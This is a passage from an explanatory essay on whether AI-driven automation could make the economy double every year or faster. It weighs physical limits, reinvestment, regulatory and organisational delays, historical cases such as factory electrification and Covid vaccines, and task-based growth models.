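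The same reasoning applies to mines. One of Forethought's readers pointed out that companies typically need more than a decade to explore a deposit and show that it is worth mining, nearly two years to plan and get permits, and 2.6 years to build the mine. Another participant answered that a three-year wait doesn't prevent yearly doubling, as long as companies start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This works for construction, but ten years of exploration would be harder to offset this way, because an economy that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Companies would have to find ore much faster or rely for longer on known deposits.

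Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everybody in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double at least three times before people had all the houses and cars they might want. After that, demand would have to come from new products, or from owners who want more factories for their own sake. One reply suggested arms races or projects to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion, though neither sounds like ordinary economic growth.

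Investors also need to expect customers before they will fund the boom. If most people lost their jobs and received no share of the profits, demand for houses might be weak even though people needed them.

### Smaller machines and living ones

Factories with smaller machines may reproduce capital faster than full-sized ones. One engineer roughly estimated that a machine shop that copies itself would double in about a year, similar to Binder's estimate. The doubling time fell to about five weeks when the engineer also assumed continuous operation, shorter-lived equipment and machines a fifth as long, which run faster.

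The tiny shops would make tiny products at first, but could later build larger machines. They would still need steel and chips from outside unless somebody could miniaturise steelworks and chip factories too.

Living things show that much faster doubling is physically possible. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in 16 hours to two days under good conditions, according to ZME Science. It grows on sunlight and simple nutrients, so the payback period of today's solar panels can't be a physical limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use both animals as rough guides for nanotechnology because they have brains and can react to what they sense.

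Cells also have to make their own machinery before they can divide. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* lists two limits on how fast they can divide: the size of the genome they have to copy and the time they need to build ribosomes, the large structures that make proteins. A ribosome is a little like a machine tool in Binder's model, since both have to produce more machines of their own kind.

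A replicator that could rebuild the whole economy would have to do far more than a fruit fly does. It would need to make a huge range of materials and follow detailed instructions, and in biology more complicated organisms usually reproduce more slowly. Engineers might do better than evolution, or the added complexity might cancel the advantage of small size. After a reader objected to treating fruit flies as an upper limit on speed, one of Forethought's researchers agreed that the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Forethought has continued to take weekly doubling seriously, and its 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* includes a case for it.

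Energy limits how many machines Earth can support, however fast they are. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as much power as a human body. They think world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which is 10 to 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that limit in little more than a decade.

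Waste heat could become a problem sooner. The heat a planet gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so adding 1% to the energy Earth absorbs from the sun would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, before any feedbacks. Nuclear and fossil power would add that much heat after about six doublings of today's energy use. Solar power adds less, because most of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the Earth anyway. The economy could still expand enormously within these limits, but it could not double every year for decades on Earth unless output per unit of energy also rose.

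### How much would people reinvest?

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

Full automation sets the maximum growth rate, but the actual rate also depends on what owners do with the output. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* is therefore only partly right to argue that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

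If people went on consuming 80% of output, robots would take about five times as long to double, as one of Forethought's researchers acknowledged in the comments. A one-year doubling time would become five years, or growth of about 15% a year. That is several times faster than the world economy grows today, but only half the usual threshold for explosive growth. Binder calculates that output would double every 20 months if owners reinvested half of it. He expects them to reinvest more, because companies and countries that consumed too much would soon fall behind their rivals.

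## How much do laws, organisations and habits slow the effect?

Binder expects competition to push owners into reinvesting. But an owner who wants another automated factory also needs a permit to build it, a company able to run it, and customers who trust what it makes. Laws can require a waiting period or a person's signature. Companies often have to reorganise their work before a new technology pays for itself, and people have to want to use it and learn how. Faster computers don't remove these delays by themselves, but people could choose to shorten many of them, unlike biological delays such as pregnancy.

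### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Managers had to place machines near the shaft, regardless of the order of the work, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was in use.

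Many of the first factory owners to buy an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper single-storey buildings. These changes usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon one that still worked. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, about half around 1920 and almost 80% in 1929.

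In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the slow electrification of factories to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year in the first two decades of the twentieth century, and by about 5% a year in the 1920s. David attributed roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors. Ten years of 5% growth compounds to more than 60%, so the eventual gain was large despite the long delay. It still raised the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate, and American income soon returned to its 2% growth trend.

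The delay lasted forty years partly because buildings last a long time. An accounting firm can change its software without moving to a new office, and a new firm can organise itself around AI from the start, as new factories did with motors. But a new firm would find it much harder to take over the work of a hospital or a court.

### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a company costs money before it earns any. Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year. For one year, ten of them stop serving customers and work out how to use a new technology, so output falls to $9 million. The next year, all 100 use the new methods and produce $11.5 million. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, although the real improvement is 15%. On a graph, the line dips before it climbs, roughly like a J.

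Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Official statistics count the ten employees' wages as a cost but leave out the new working methods, which are a valuable asset. After adjusting for such assets related to computers and software, they found that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The gap equals about seven years of ordinary growth, which is substantial but far too small to hide explosive growth.

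The J-curve is a reason not to dismiss AI just because national productivity has barely moved. But a company that wastes money on useless software also has costs without benefits, so a dip in productivity doesn't mean a rise will follow. Whether companies are changing how they work is more informative.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Almost nine in ten organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2026, but only 46% had got beyond pilot projects, according to a McKinsey report described in The Tribune's *AI growth outpacing infrastructure, organisational change, creating new bottlenecks* (2026). Outside a small group of top performers, only about a quarter of respondents had redesigned their workflows around AI. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which 37% said AI contributed to their operating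 profits.

Other measures give much lower figures. *AI anxiety*, a February 2026 post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports that fewer than one in five American business establishments used AI. This is consistent with McKinsey's figure, which counts a multinational as a user if one department has a chatbot, whereas the American figure counts individual workplaces, including many small ones. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey of employees by the accounting firm PwC, in which 14% used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents.

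The share of working time spent using AI is probably the most useful measure. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimated in slides for a World Bank conference that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI saves a quarter of each hour in which people use it. If people used it for half of all working hours with the same saving, productivity would rise by 12.5%. Over ten years, that would add a little over one percentage point to annual growth. A much larger effect would require AI to save more of each hour, and the history of electric motors suggests that this depends on redesigning the work.

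Some of the reluctance to use AI is sensible. Hundreds of American hospitals installed software from the company Epic to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Better systems will have to overcome the distrust that such failures create, and doctors can only find out whether a system deserves their trust by watching how it performs on real patients.

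People may also take part of the gain as free time. *AI anxiety* cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who points out that output need not grow as fast as productivity if households choose to work less. If workers became 15% more productive and cut their hours by 10%, output would rise by only 3.5%, though they might be very happy with the arrangement. Shorter working hours wouldn't slow an economy in which machines did all the work.

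### Thirteen years for a drug

Rules that require waiting matter most in medicine. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long a typical new drug takes:

| Stage | Years | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a promising molecule and refining it | 4.5 | Mostly design and laboratory work |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 | Mostly biological waiting |
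| Three rounds of human trials | 6.5 | Biological waiting, recruitment and paperwork |
| Regulatory submission and launch | 1.5 | Administration |

If computers made the first stage, design, instant, the total would fall from 13.5 years to 9, which is 1.5 times as fast. Instant approval as well would bring it down to 7.5 years. Human trials take 6.5 of those years. If doctors have to follow patients for one year in each of the three rounds, biology accounts for three years of the trials. The other 3.5 are spent finding patients, signing contracts with hospitals, analysing results and deciding whether to pay for the next round. Counting the one remaining year as biological waiting too, design takes 4.5 years, biological waiting 4 and administration 5. Removing both design and administration would make the process 3.4 times as fast.

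AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail. If twice as many succeeded, the same hospitals and volunteers would produce twice as many new drugs a year, even if each drug took just as long.

Besiroglu also expects AI to reduce the number of tests needed and let researchers run more of them at once. Engineers could launch a hundred different rocket designs together, instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying again the following year. He accepts that this might be wasteful, but a much richer economy could afford it. Running tests at the same time works less well when nobody can think of the right second design until the first has failed.

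### The Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 several companies developed vaccines in less than a year, compared with about a decade for a typical vaccine and four years for the previous record, a mumps vaccine from the 1960s. The American company Moderna, working with government scientists, needed two days for the design:

| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design, after publication of the virus's genome | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 |
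| Making and checking the first doses | 13 January – 16 March | 63 |
| Early human trials | 16 March – 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 27 July – 16 November | 112 |
| Preparing the application and emergency review | 16 November – 18 December | 32 |

Design took two days, or 0.6% of the schedule, so faster computers could have saved almost no time at that stage. It also relied on years of earlier research into related viruses. Most of the speed-up came from changes in how people organised the work. The American government committed roughly $18 billion to several vaccines and paid companies to build up production before anyone knew which would work. Companies planned each trial while the previous one was still running. American regulators reviewed Moderna's application in 18 days, whereas an ordinary review takes most of a year.

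The spread of the disease helped too. A vaccine trial ends when enough people have fallen ill for researchers to compare the two groups, so the time it needs is roughly

months = cases needed / (unvaccinated volunteers × share infected each month)

With 15,000 unvaccinated volunteers and 1% of them infected each month, researchers would see 150 cases in one month. If the disease were ten times rarer, they would need ten months or ten times as many volunteers to see the same number. Deliberately infecting volunteers could shorten the wait, but the first such trial for Covid-19 didn't begin until 2021, because many doctors thought it too dangerous without a reliable treatment.

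Developing vaccines this quickly had drawbacks. Governments paid in advance for some vaccines that failed, including one from the German company CureVac. Moderna's emergency authorisation relied on about two months of safety data for a typical volunteer, and full approval took another 13 months. Doctors later found that AstraZeneca's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in very rare cases. If a side effect affects one person in 50,000, a trial with 15,000 vaccinated volunteers will most likely include no cases. A slower trial of the same size would probably have missed it too, but a slower rollout would have exposed fewer people before doctors noticed.

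Some delays are easy to remove. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested existing drugs on hospital patients with Covid-19, enrolled its first patient nine days after researchers drafted the plan. Within a hundred days it had found that dexamethasone, an inexpensive steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. Doctors had to collect very little data, and the trial ran inside an existing national health service.

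Institutions can sometimes work ten times faster, and biology evidently doesn't account for most of the decade that development usually takes. But governments achieved this speed-up for a few products that the whole world wanted at once, while many other clinical trials stopped. Giving every new drug the same priority would be much harder, because the numbers of hospitals, patients and regulators are limited.

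### Cheap writing and scarce reviewers

Faster computing can also slow human review. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post their papers on arXiv, a free website where volunteer moderators check submissions before they appear. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The doubling time fell from about seven and a half years to about two, and Boboris names advanced AI tools as one cause. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

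If each paper took a quarter of an hour to check, 40,363 papers would need about 10,000 hours a month, or some 60 full-time staff. On 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced a temporary limit of two new papers a month per author while it improves its moderation tools. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This isn't very surprising, because the cap doesn't limit the number of authors, and most researchers write fewer than two papers a month. The cap also treats a productive mathematician the same as someone who posts generated filler.

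SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, went further and turned away most papers about AI for around three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

Machines may eventually do much of this checking, as they already do for computer-readable proofs. Human review could still cause delays, because a judge or a hospital ethics committee takes responsibility for a decision as well as looking for mistakes. The law may go on requiring a person to take that responsibility even after machines make fewer mistakes than people do.

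### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton, have built a general theory from delays like these. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which the two writers also call normal despite their enormous effects. Researchers may invent a better language model in months, but others then have to turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals then try it, and finally companies and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit. According to a summary in the legal journal Jotwell, buying more chips from Nvidia cannot speed up the later stages.

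Slow adoption may also hold back the technology itself. In the World Bank slides, Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing real work, as self-driving cars had to learn on real roads. If a law firm won't let an AI system handle cases, the system can't learn from its mistakes there. This is plausible for work that can only be checked in the real world. It applies much less to mathematics and programming, where AI can improve without being adopted, by generating its own problems and checking the answers.

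Clancy argues that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow growth. An American carmaker usually has to sell through a dealer, a builder needs planning permission, and plumbers, accountants and beauticians need licences. Clancy doesn't think any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks they add up because each part of the economy has a different one. He expects people to update the rules eventually, but through democratic politics, which is slow and messy.

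Besiroglu replied that the profits from AI would be large enough to get such rules changed or bypassed. Clancy noted that this assumes AI has already become immensely powerful, which the bottlenecks might prevent. The reply is therefore partly circular, but not entirely, because AI could become very valuable in the less regulated half of the economy and give its owners the money to lobby for changes in the other half.

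Another objection is that AI may not need the kind of redesign that electric motors did. Binder expects AI that can do whole jobs to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains, since companies already know what to do with a good employee. He adds that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. AI might also draw up plans for a better factory, which an electric motor couldn't do. These arguments are convincing for a firm that replaces one absent engineer, but less so for a firm that wants to replace all of them, because somebody still has to decide what the machines may do, what data they may see and who is liable for their mistakes.

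*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but disputes that this makes AI similar to past technologies. The history of electricity supports that objection. An observer in 1899 would have seen a slow, steady rise in the use of motors, with no sign of the faster growth that came in the 1920s. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that treating AI like past technologies is the right approach unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

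### What existing rules cost

If regulation were the main limit on growth, we might expect deregulation to raise growth dramatically. In 2001, British Columbia, Canada, began measuring its regulations and set a target for reducing them. In a set of slides, McLaughlin (2024) credits the reform with cutting regulation by 40% and raising the growth rate by 1.2 percentage points. McLaughlin also notes that the province had grown slowly in the 1990s, so some of the improvement may have been an ordinary recovery.

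*Anti-Growth Safetyism*, published in Works in Progress, discusses a much larger estimate from a book by the engineer J. Storrs Hall. Hall concluded that without the regulations that built up during the twentieth century, the median American household would have earned $185,000 in 2011, three times the actual figure. Tripling income over sixty years would take about 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. This is hard to believe, since no rich country with lighter rules has sustained anything like that much extra growth at the technological frontier.

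Adding 1.2 percentage points to annual growth of 2% would cut the economy's doubling time from 35 years to 22, and adding 1.8 points would cut it to about 18. Even if both estimates were right, today's rules would explain little of the gap between the present economy and one that doubles every year. They could matter much more in a fully automated economy, because the other limits would be weaker.

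### Waiting times and limits on numbers

The lag formula used earlier for factory construction gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that machines do all the work and that, without delays, the economy would grow at Binder's free-labour rate of 0.61 a year. Now suppose that every new piece of capital has to wait for a permit before it can produce anything:

| Wait for every piece of new capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
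|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1.1 years |
| 2 years | 38% | 2.2 years |
| 5 years | 24% | 3.3 years |
| 10 years | 16% | 4.8 years |

A five-year wait would keep growth below the usual threshold for explosive growth, which supports the sceptics. But even with a ten-year wait, the economy would double about seven times as fast as America's does today. If people also consumed half of what would otherwise go into growth, the doubling time would rise only to about six and a half years. Companies could reduce the effect of the wait by applying for permits long before they needed them.

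Forethought describes Binder's result as annual doubling even under heavy regulation. His data include any equipment and services that companies bought to comply with the rules of 2017, but not the years they spent waiting for permission. The table is a better guide to those delays.

A limit on the number of approvals restricts growth much more than a delay does. If human inspectors can approve only 1,000 factories a year, an economy with 10,000 factories can add 10% in a year, but one with 100,000 can add only 1%. The growth rate falls as the economy gets bigger, however fast the machines are. Companies could get around this by building larger factories, and the government could let machines do the inspections. Unless one of these happened, a shortage of inspectors could keep growth close to its historical rate, which a delay alone could not do.

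### Would regulation have to be global?

Besiroglu and Ege Erdil doubt that governments could keep such limits in place for long. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, they describe three ways to restrict AI: limiting large training runs, banning some uses, such as unsupervised work in courts and hospitals, and using intellectual property law to keep data from developers. They argue that such rules would have to cover most of the world and last for decades to hold growth near its historical rate.

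Rules on AI training would get harder to enforce over time. Besiroglu told Clancy in 2023 that the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million would cost around $10,000 ten years later. A government that began by monitoring a few large data centres would eventually have to monitor hobbyists. The human brain shows that intelligence is possible with very little energy and data, so it isn't clear where costs would stop falling.

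Erdil and Besiroglu give the historical example of England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting certain machines. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament abandoned the policy in the 1840s. The example shows how easily people evade export bans, but keeping a technology from foreigners who want it is harder than persuading a country's own citizens not to use something they fear.

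Nuclear power is a harder case for Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. Many rich countries restricted it over the same few decades, though no treaty required it, because their voters had similar worries. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, which several countries acquired despite international efforts to stop them, because AI offers much greater wealth and a military advantage. They conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, but they don't rule it out.

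Binder makes the point about competition more strongly, arguing that if one American state bans the robots, investors will build in another. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China will soon have a far larger industrial base, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

The arithmetic supports his argument once growth has started. If a country with 1% of world output doubled its economy every year while the rest of the world's economy doubled every twenty years, annual world growth would pass 30% after about six years. A year later, that country would produce more than all the others combined. But it would need enough ore, land and energy, and other countries might well blockade or attack it before then.

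Competition is a weaker force at the beginning. A small country that wanted to start such a boom would have to import advanced chips and machine tools, which only a few countries make. If those countries agreed not to sell, they might delay the boom for some years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such an agreement would last. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they restate their view that adoption will be slow, but they also argue that attempts to keep powerful AI from other countries would be constantly undermined, because the basic techniques are well known and rivals can catch up within months.

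On bans, then, they are closer to Erdil and Besiroglu than one might expect. The two sides disagree about ordinary friction, which needs no coordination because every country has its own licences, planning rules, cautious managers and nervous customers. Binder replies that such friction could delay the boom by a few years but not prevent it, and that this hardly matters when nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair answer to whether rapid growth will ever happen, but a delay of ten years matters a great deal when estimating how large the economy will be in 2040.

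### Slowing down on purpose

Some of the rules that cause delay may be worth having, though much of this debate treats delay as a drawback. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that it could be prudent to put safety and social welfare ahead of growth. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that very fast progress would force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They might have to deal with new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that use AI to stay in power, and digital beings whose welfare could matter morally.

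Governments usually take years to make far simpler decisions. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. An economy that doubled every year would have grown almost tenfold in that time. Lawmakers could use AI to draft and analyse laws faster, but the public would still need time to understand what was happening and to vote on it.

How much growth people should give up for safety depends partly on how much they value becoming richer. People who already have plenty gain little from more consumption and have a lot to lose in a catastrophe, so we would normally expect richer societies to give up more growth for safety. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell pointed out that new goods can reverse this relationship. If further growth offered something people wanted very badly, such as a cure for ageing, they might accept more danger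 to get it sooner.

Each month of waiting for a Covid-19 vaccine also led to many deaths, and delay does the same, less visibly, with other diseases that faster research could cure. This makes a general slowdown hard to justify when governments could instead slow the activities that might cause irreversible harm, such as work on dangerous viruses, and speed up the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments invested in society's defences against misuse, partly because a criminal can use a new AI system immediately, while a hospital takes years to adapt to it.

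## What happens to growth as bottlenecks are automated one by one?

A hospital will probably automate its billing long before its night shift. Automation has spread through the whole economy in the same way, reaching some tasks decades before others. Each newly automated task might speed up growth a little, or growth might hardly change until machines can do the last few tasks.

### Steady automation can mean steady growth

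Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the basic result in 2019. Suppose that output requires many tasks and that σ, here the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. Machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest. Jones and Tonetti give a simple version of the mechanism, in which output is

Y = [(B·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (A·L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

with

A = a / (1 − β)^(1/(1−σ))

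B = b / β^(1/(1−σ))

K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers, and a and b measure how productive a worker and a machine are at a single task. When machines take over a task, the workers who did it move to the remaining tasks. Each of those tasks then has more workers, so A rises. The machines have more tasks to cover, so B falls, but this hardly matters once machines do most of the work.

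Now suppose that machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. Then A grows at the rate

g = x / (1 − σ)

and output per person eventually grows at the same rate, provided people keep investing a constant share of output. With σ at 0.3 and x at 1.4%, growth is 2% a year forever. If machines start with half of all tasks, they reach 75% after fifty years and 87.5% after another fifty. Each halving of the human share multiplies income by 2.7, so the economy can automate for centuries without any acceleration.

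This changes if machines take over the last essential task. Labour then no longer limits output, which becomes Y = B·K, and growth is

g = i·B − d

where i is the share of output that people invest and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. If each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out, growth is 3%. So nothing dramatic need happen on the day machines take over the last task. But if machines then become 4% more productive each year, growth reaches 11% after about 17 years and 27% after about 35. In the model it keeps rising without limit, although a real economy would run short of ore, energy or space.

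### What machines have contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti add detail to this model and fit it to American data. In their version, machines and people can improve at different rates on each task, and a firm switches a task to machines when they become as cheap as people, so the switch itself saves nothing. But if a car plant replaces a welder with an equally expensive robot, and robots improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than welders, the robot will have a twofold advantage after twenty years.

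Their growth accounting follows from this:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × how much faster machines improve than people

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks, plus anything else that raises productivity. Productivity in American business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, with a baseline of about −0.1% and a machine contribution of 0.35 × 3.6%. The official figures already exclude the effect of better education, which helps explain the negative baseline. Jones and Tonetti guess that today's graduates are only slightly better than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

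To get these figures, they needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did at different dates. By these estimates, machines did a third of tasks across business as a whole in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

They then calculated how much growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks:

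| Sector | Productivity growth per year | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Machines' yearly lead over people in improvement | Growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Farming, from 1950 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers and electronics, from 1987 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
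| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The last two columns are lower bounds, and they depend on the plausible assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. If no new tasks had been automated after 1950, the Baumol effect would have reduced machines' share of income almost to zero as they improved at their limited set of tasks, and further improvements would have added almost nothing.

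The weakest part of the calculation is ChatGPT's estimate of automation rates. Halving those rates cuts the lead of machines over people in business as a whole from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report this check and call the measurement "heroic". The table is less precise than it looks, because it would be very hard for anybody to say what fraction of motor manufacturing was automated in 1957.

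### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which automation leads to more automation. Machines produce goods, some of the goods fund research, and research improves machines, which then take over more tasks. They set σ at 0.3, investment at 20% of output and population growth at 1% a year. They assume that people get 0.5% better at each task every year and that ideas get harder to find at roughly the rate Bloom and his co-authors measured.

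They simulate two speeds of progress. On the slow path, machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points a year. On the fast path, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, which gives them a lead of 9.5 points a year. The name is slightly exaggerated, because at that rate the machines' advantage doubles roughly every seven years, whereas the density of computer chips doubled about every two.

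The results have changed between versions:

| | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow path: income above the old trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Slow path: income above the old trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Fast path: growth at the start | – | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Fast path: growth in 2030 | – | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Fast path: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The newest version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), came out as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November and may have changed these figures again.

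In the May slides, growth on the slow path rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, then to 2.6% and 3.0% over the following decades. In the March version, it reaches only 2.5% by 2075, still a doubling time of 28 years. On the fast path, the doubling time falls from 15 years at the start to under six in 2040. In the March version, income on this path becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

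The simulations start in 2020. On the fast path, American income per person would have grown by 4% to 7% a year since then, but it has grown more slowly. If the same path began in 2026, growth would reach 13% a year in about 2046.

Each path can end in three ways. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people always keep a few per cent of essential tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. The third possibility lies between these two: the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. On the slow path, the three outcomes look almost identical for the next 75 years, so observers in 2080 could see growth gently accelerating and still not know whether it would later explode or slump.

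### How close the slow path comes to exploding

The in-between case depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Extra output pays for research and machines, which raise output again. If Φ is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and growth settles down. Above 1, it explodes. The March version gives a rough formula:

Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + x / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

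On the slow path, Φ is close to 1, and a more exact calculation gives 0.95. Growth of income per person would then level off at 19% a year, enough to double incomes every four years. The economy would take well over a century to get near that rate. With Φ at 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9%. In the January version, Φ was above 1 and the slow path ended in a growth explosion. Small changes in the inputs therefore greatly change the long-run forecast but have little effect on the forecast for 2060.

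The formula also shows which assumptions matter most. The table varies two of them, keeping people's improvement at 0.5% and the growth of total output at 3%:

| Remaining human tasks automated per year (x) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85%, half the historical estimate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7%, the historical estimate | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4%, as in the computer industry | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

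*Approximate values of Φ. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1.*

Within these ranges, the pace of automation matters more than the elasticity. If people do 19% of tasks today and eventually do only 1%, A would rise about 67-fold with σ at 0.3. That is 4.2% a year if the change takes a century and 21% if it takes twenty years. Changing σ to 0.2 lowers the twenty-year rate only to 18%. Output could keep up with A over twenty years only if people invested far more than they do now, because they would have to build the machines for all those tasks.

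The elasticity of substitution (σ) affects the losses from failures much more than the gains from automation. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites a result from Jones and Tonetti's paper about tasks worth 1% of output. If productivity on those tasks rises tenfold, output rises by less than 1%. If it falls tenfold, output immediately drops by 68%. A drop that large implies that σ is about 0.2. If σ were 0.5, output would fall by only 8%.

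A 68% fall in output is believable for electricity, but not for most inputs that earn 1% of income. In April 2020 American air travel fell by about 95%, yet output that quarter was only about 9% lower than in the previous quarter, and most of that drop in output had other causes. People could often hold a video call or stay at home instead of flying. Tasks inside a firm may be harder to replace, but the example suggests that an elasticity of 0.2 is too low for at least part of the economy.

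### What the critics would change

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% on Jones's fast path. Jones and Tonetti mention tasks that people will probably keep for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused dementia patient overnight. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth. He thinks the slow path implies that machines won't match people at general work until the 2040s or later, and that this difference in timing explains nearly all the disagreement about growth.

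McCluskey's main evidence is the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR. He points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many different tasks. That is a fair criticism of using past automation to predict the future. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, and his claim that the same trend applies to physical tasks needs evidence. He also attributes the slow growth in Jones's results mostly to the elasticity. The Φ table suggests that the pace of automation matters more, which supports McCluskey's decision to concentrate on robots.

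Coey objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas, so an improvement in AI cannot speed up the next improvement in AI while leaving dentistry unchanged. Coey suggests adding separate stocks for different kinds of ideas, and a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI. If digital workers could do every remaining task, the economy would be fully automated. If they could do only desk work, physical tasks would still limit output, so adding digital workers to the model would speed up growth a lot only if robots improved too.

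Coey also doubts that research will keep getting harder at the historical rate, because AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti set the return to research at one third. Raising it to one half would raise Φ on the slow path from 0.95 to about 1.4, so growth would eventually explode. However, their rough formula for the time until an explosion,

years = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth)

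gives more than a century when growth starts at 2%. Better research tools alone would change the slow path's ending without making much difference to anyone alive today. For that, machines would have to take over the remaining tasks much faster.

### Increasing returns after the last bottleneck

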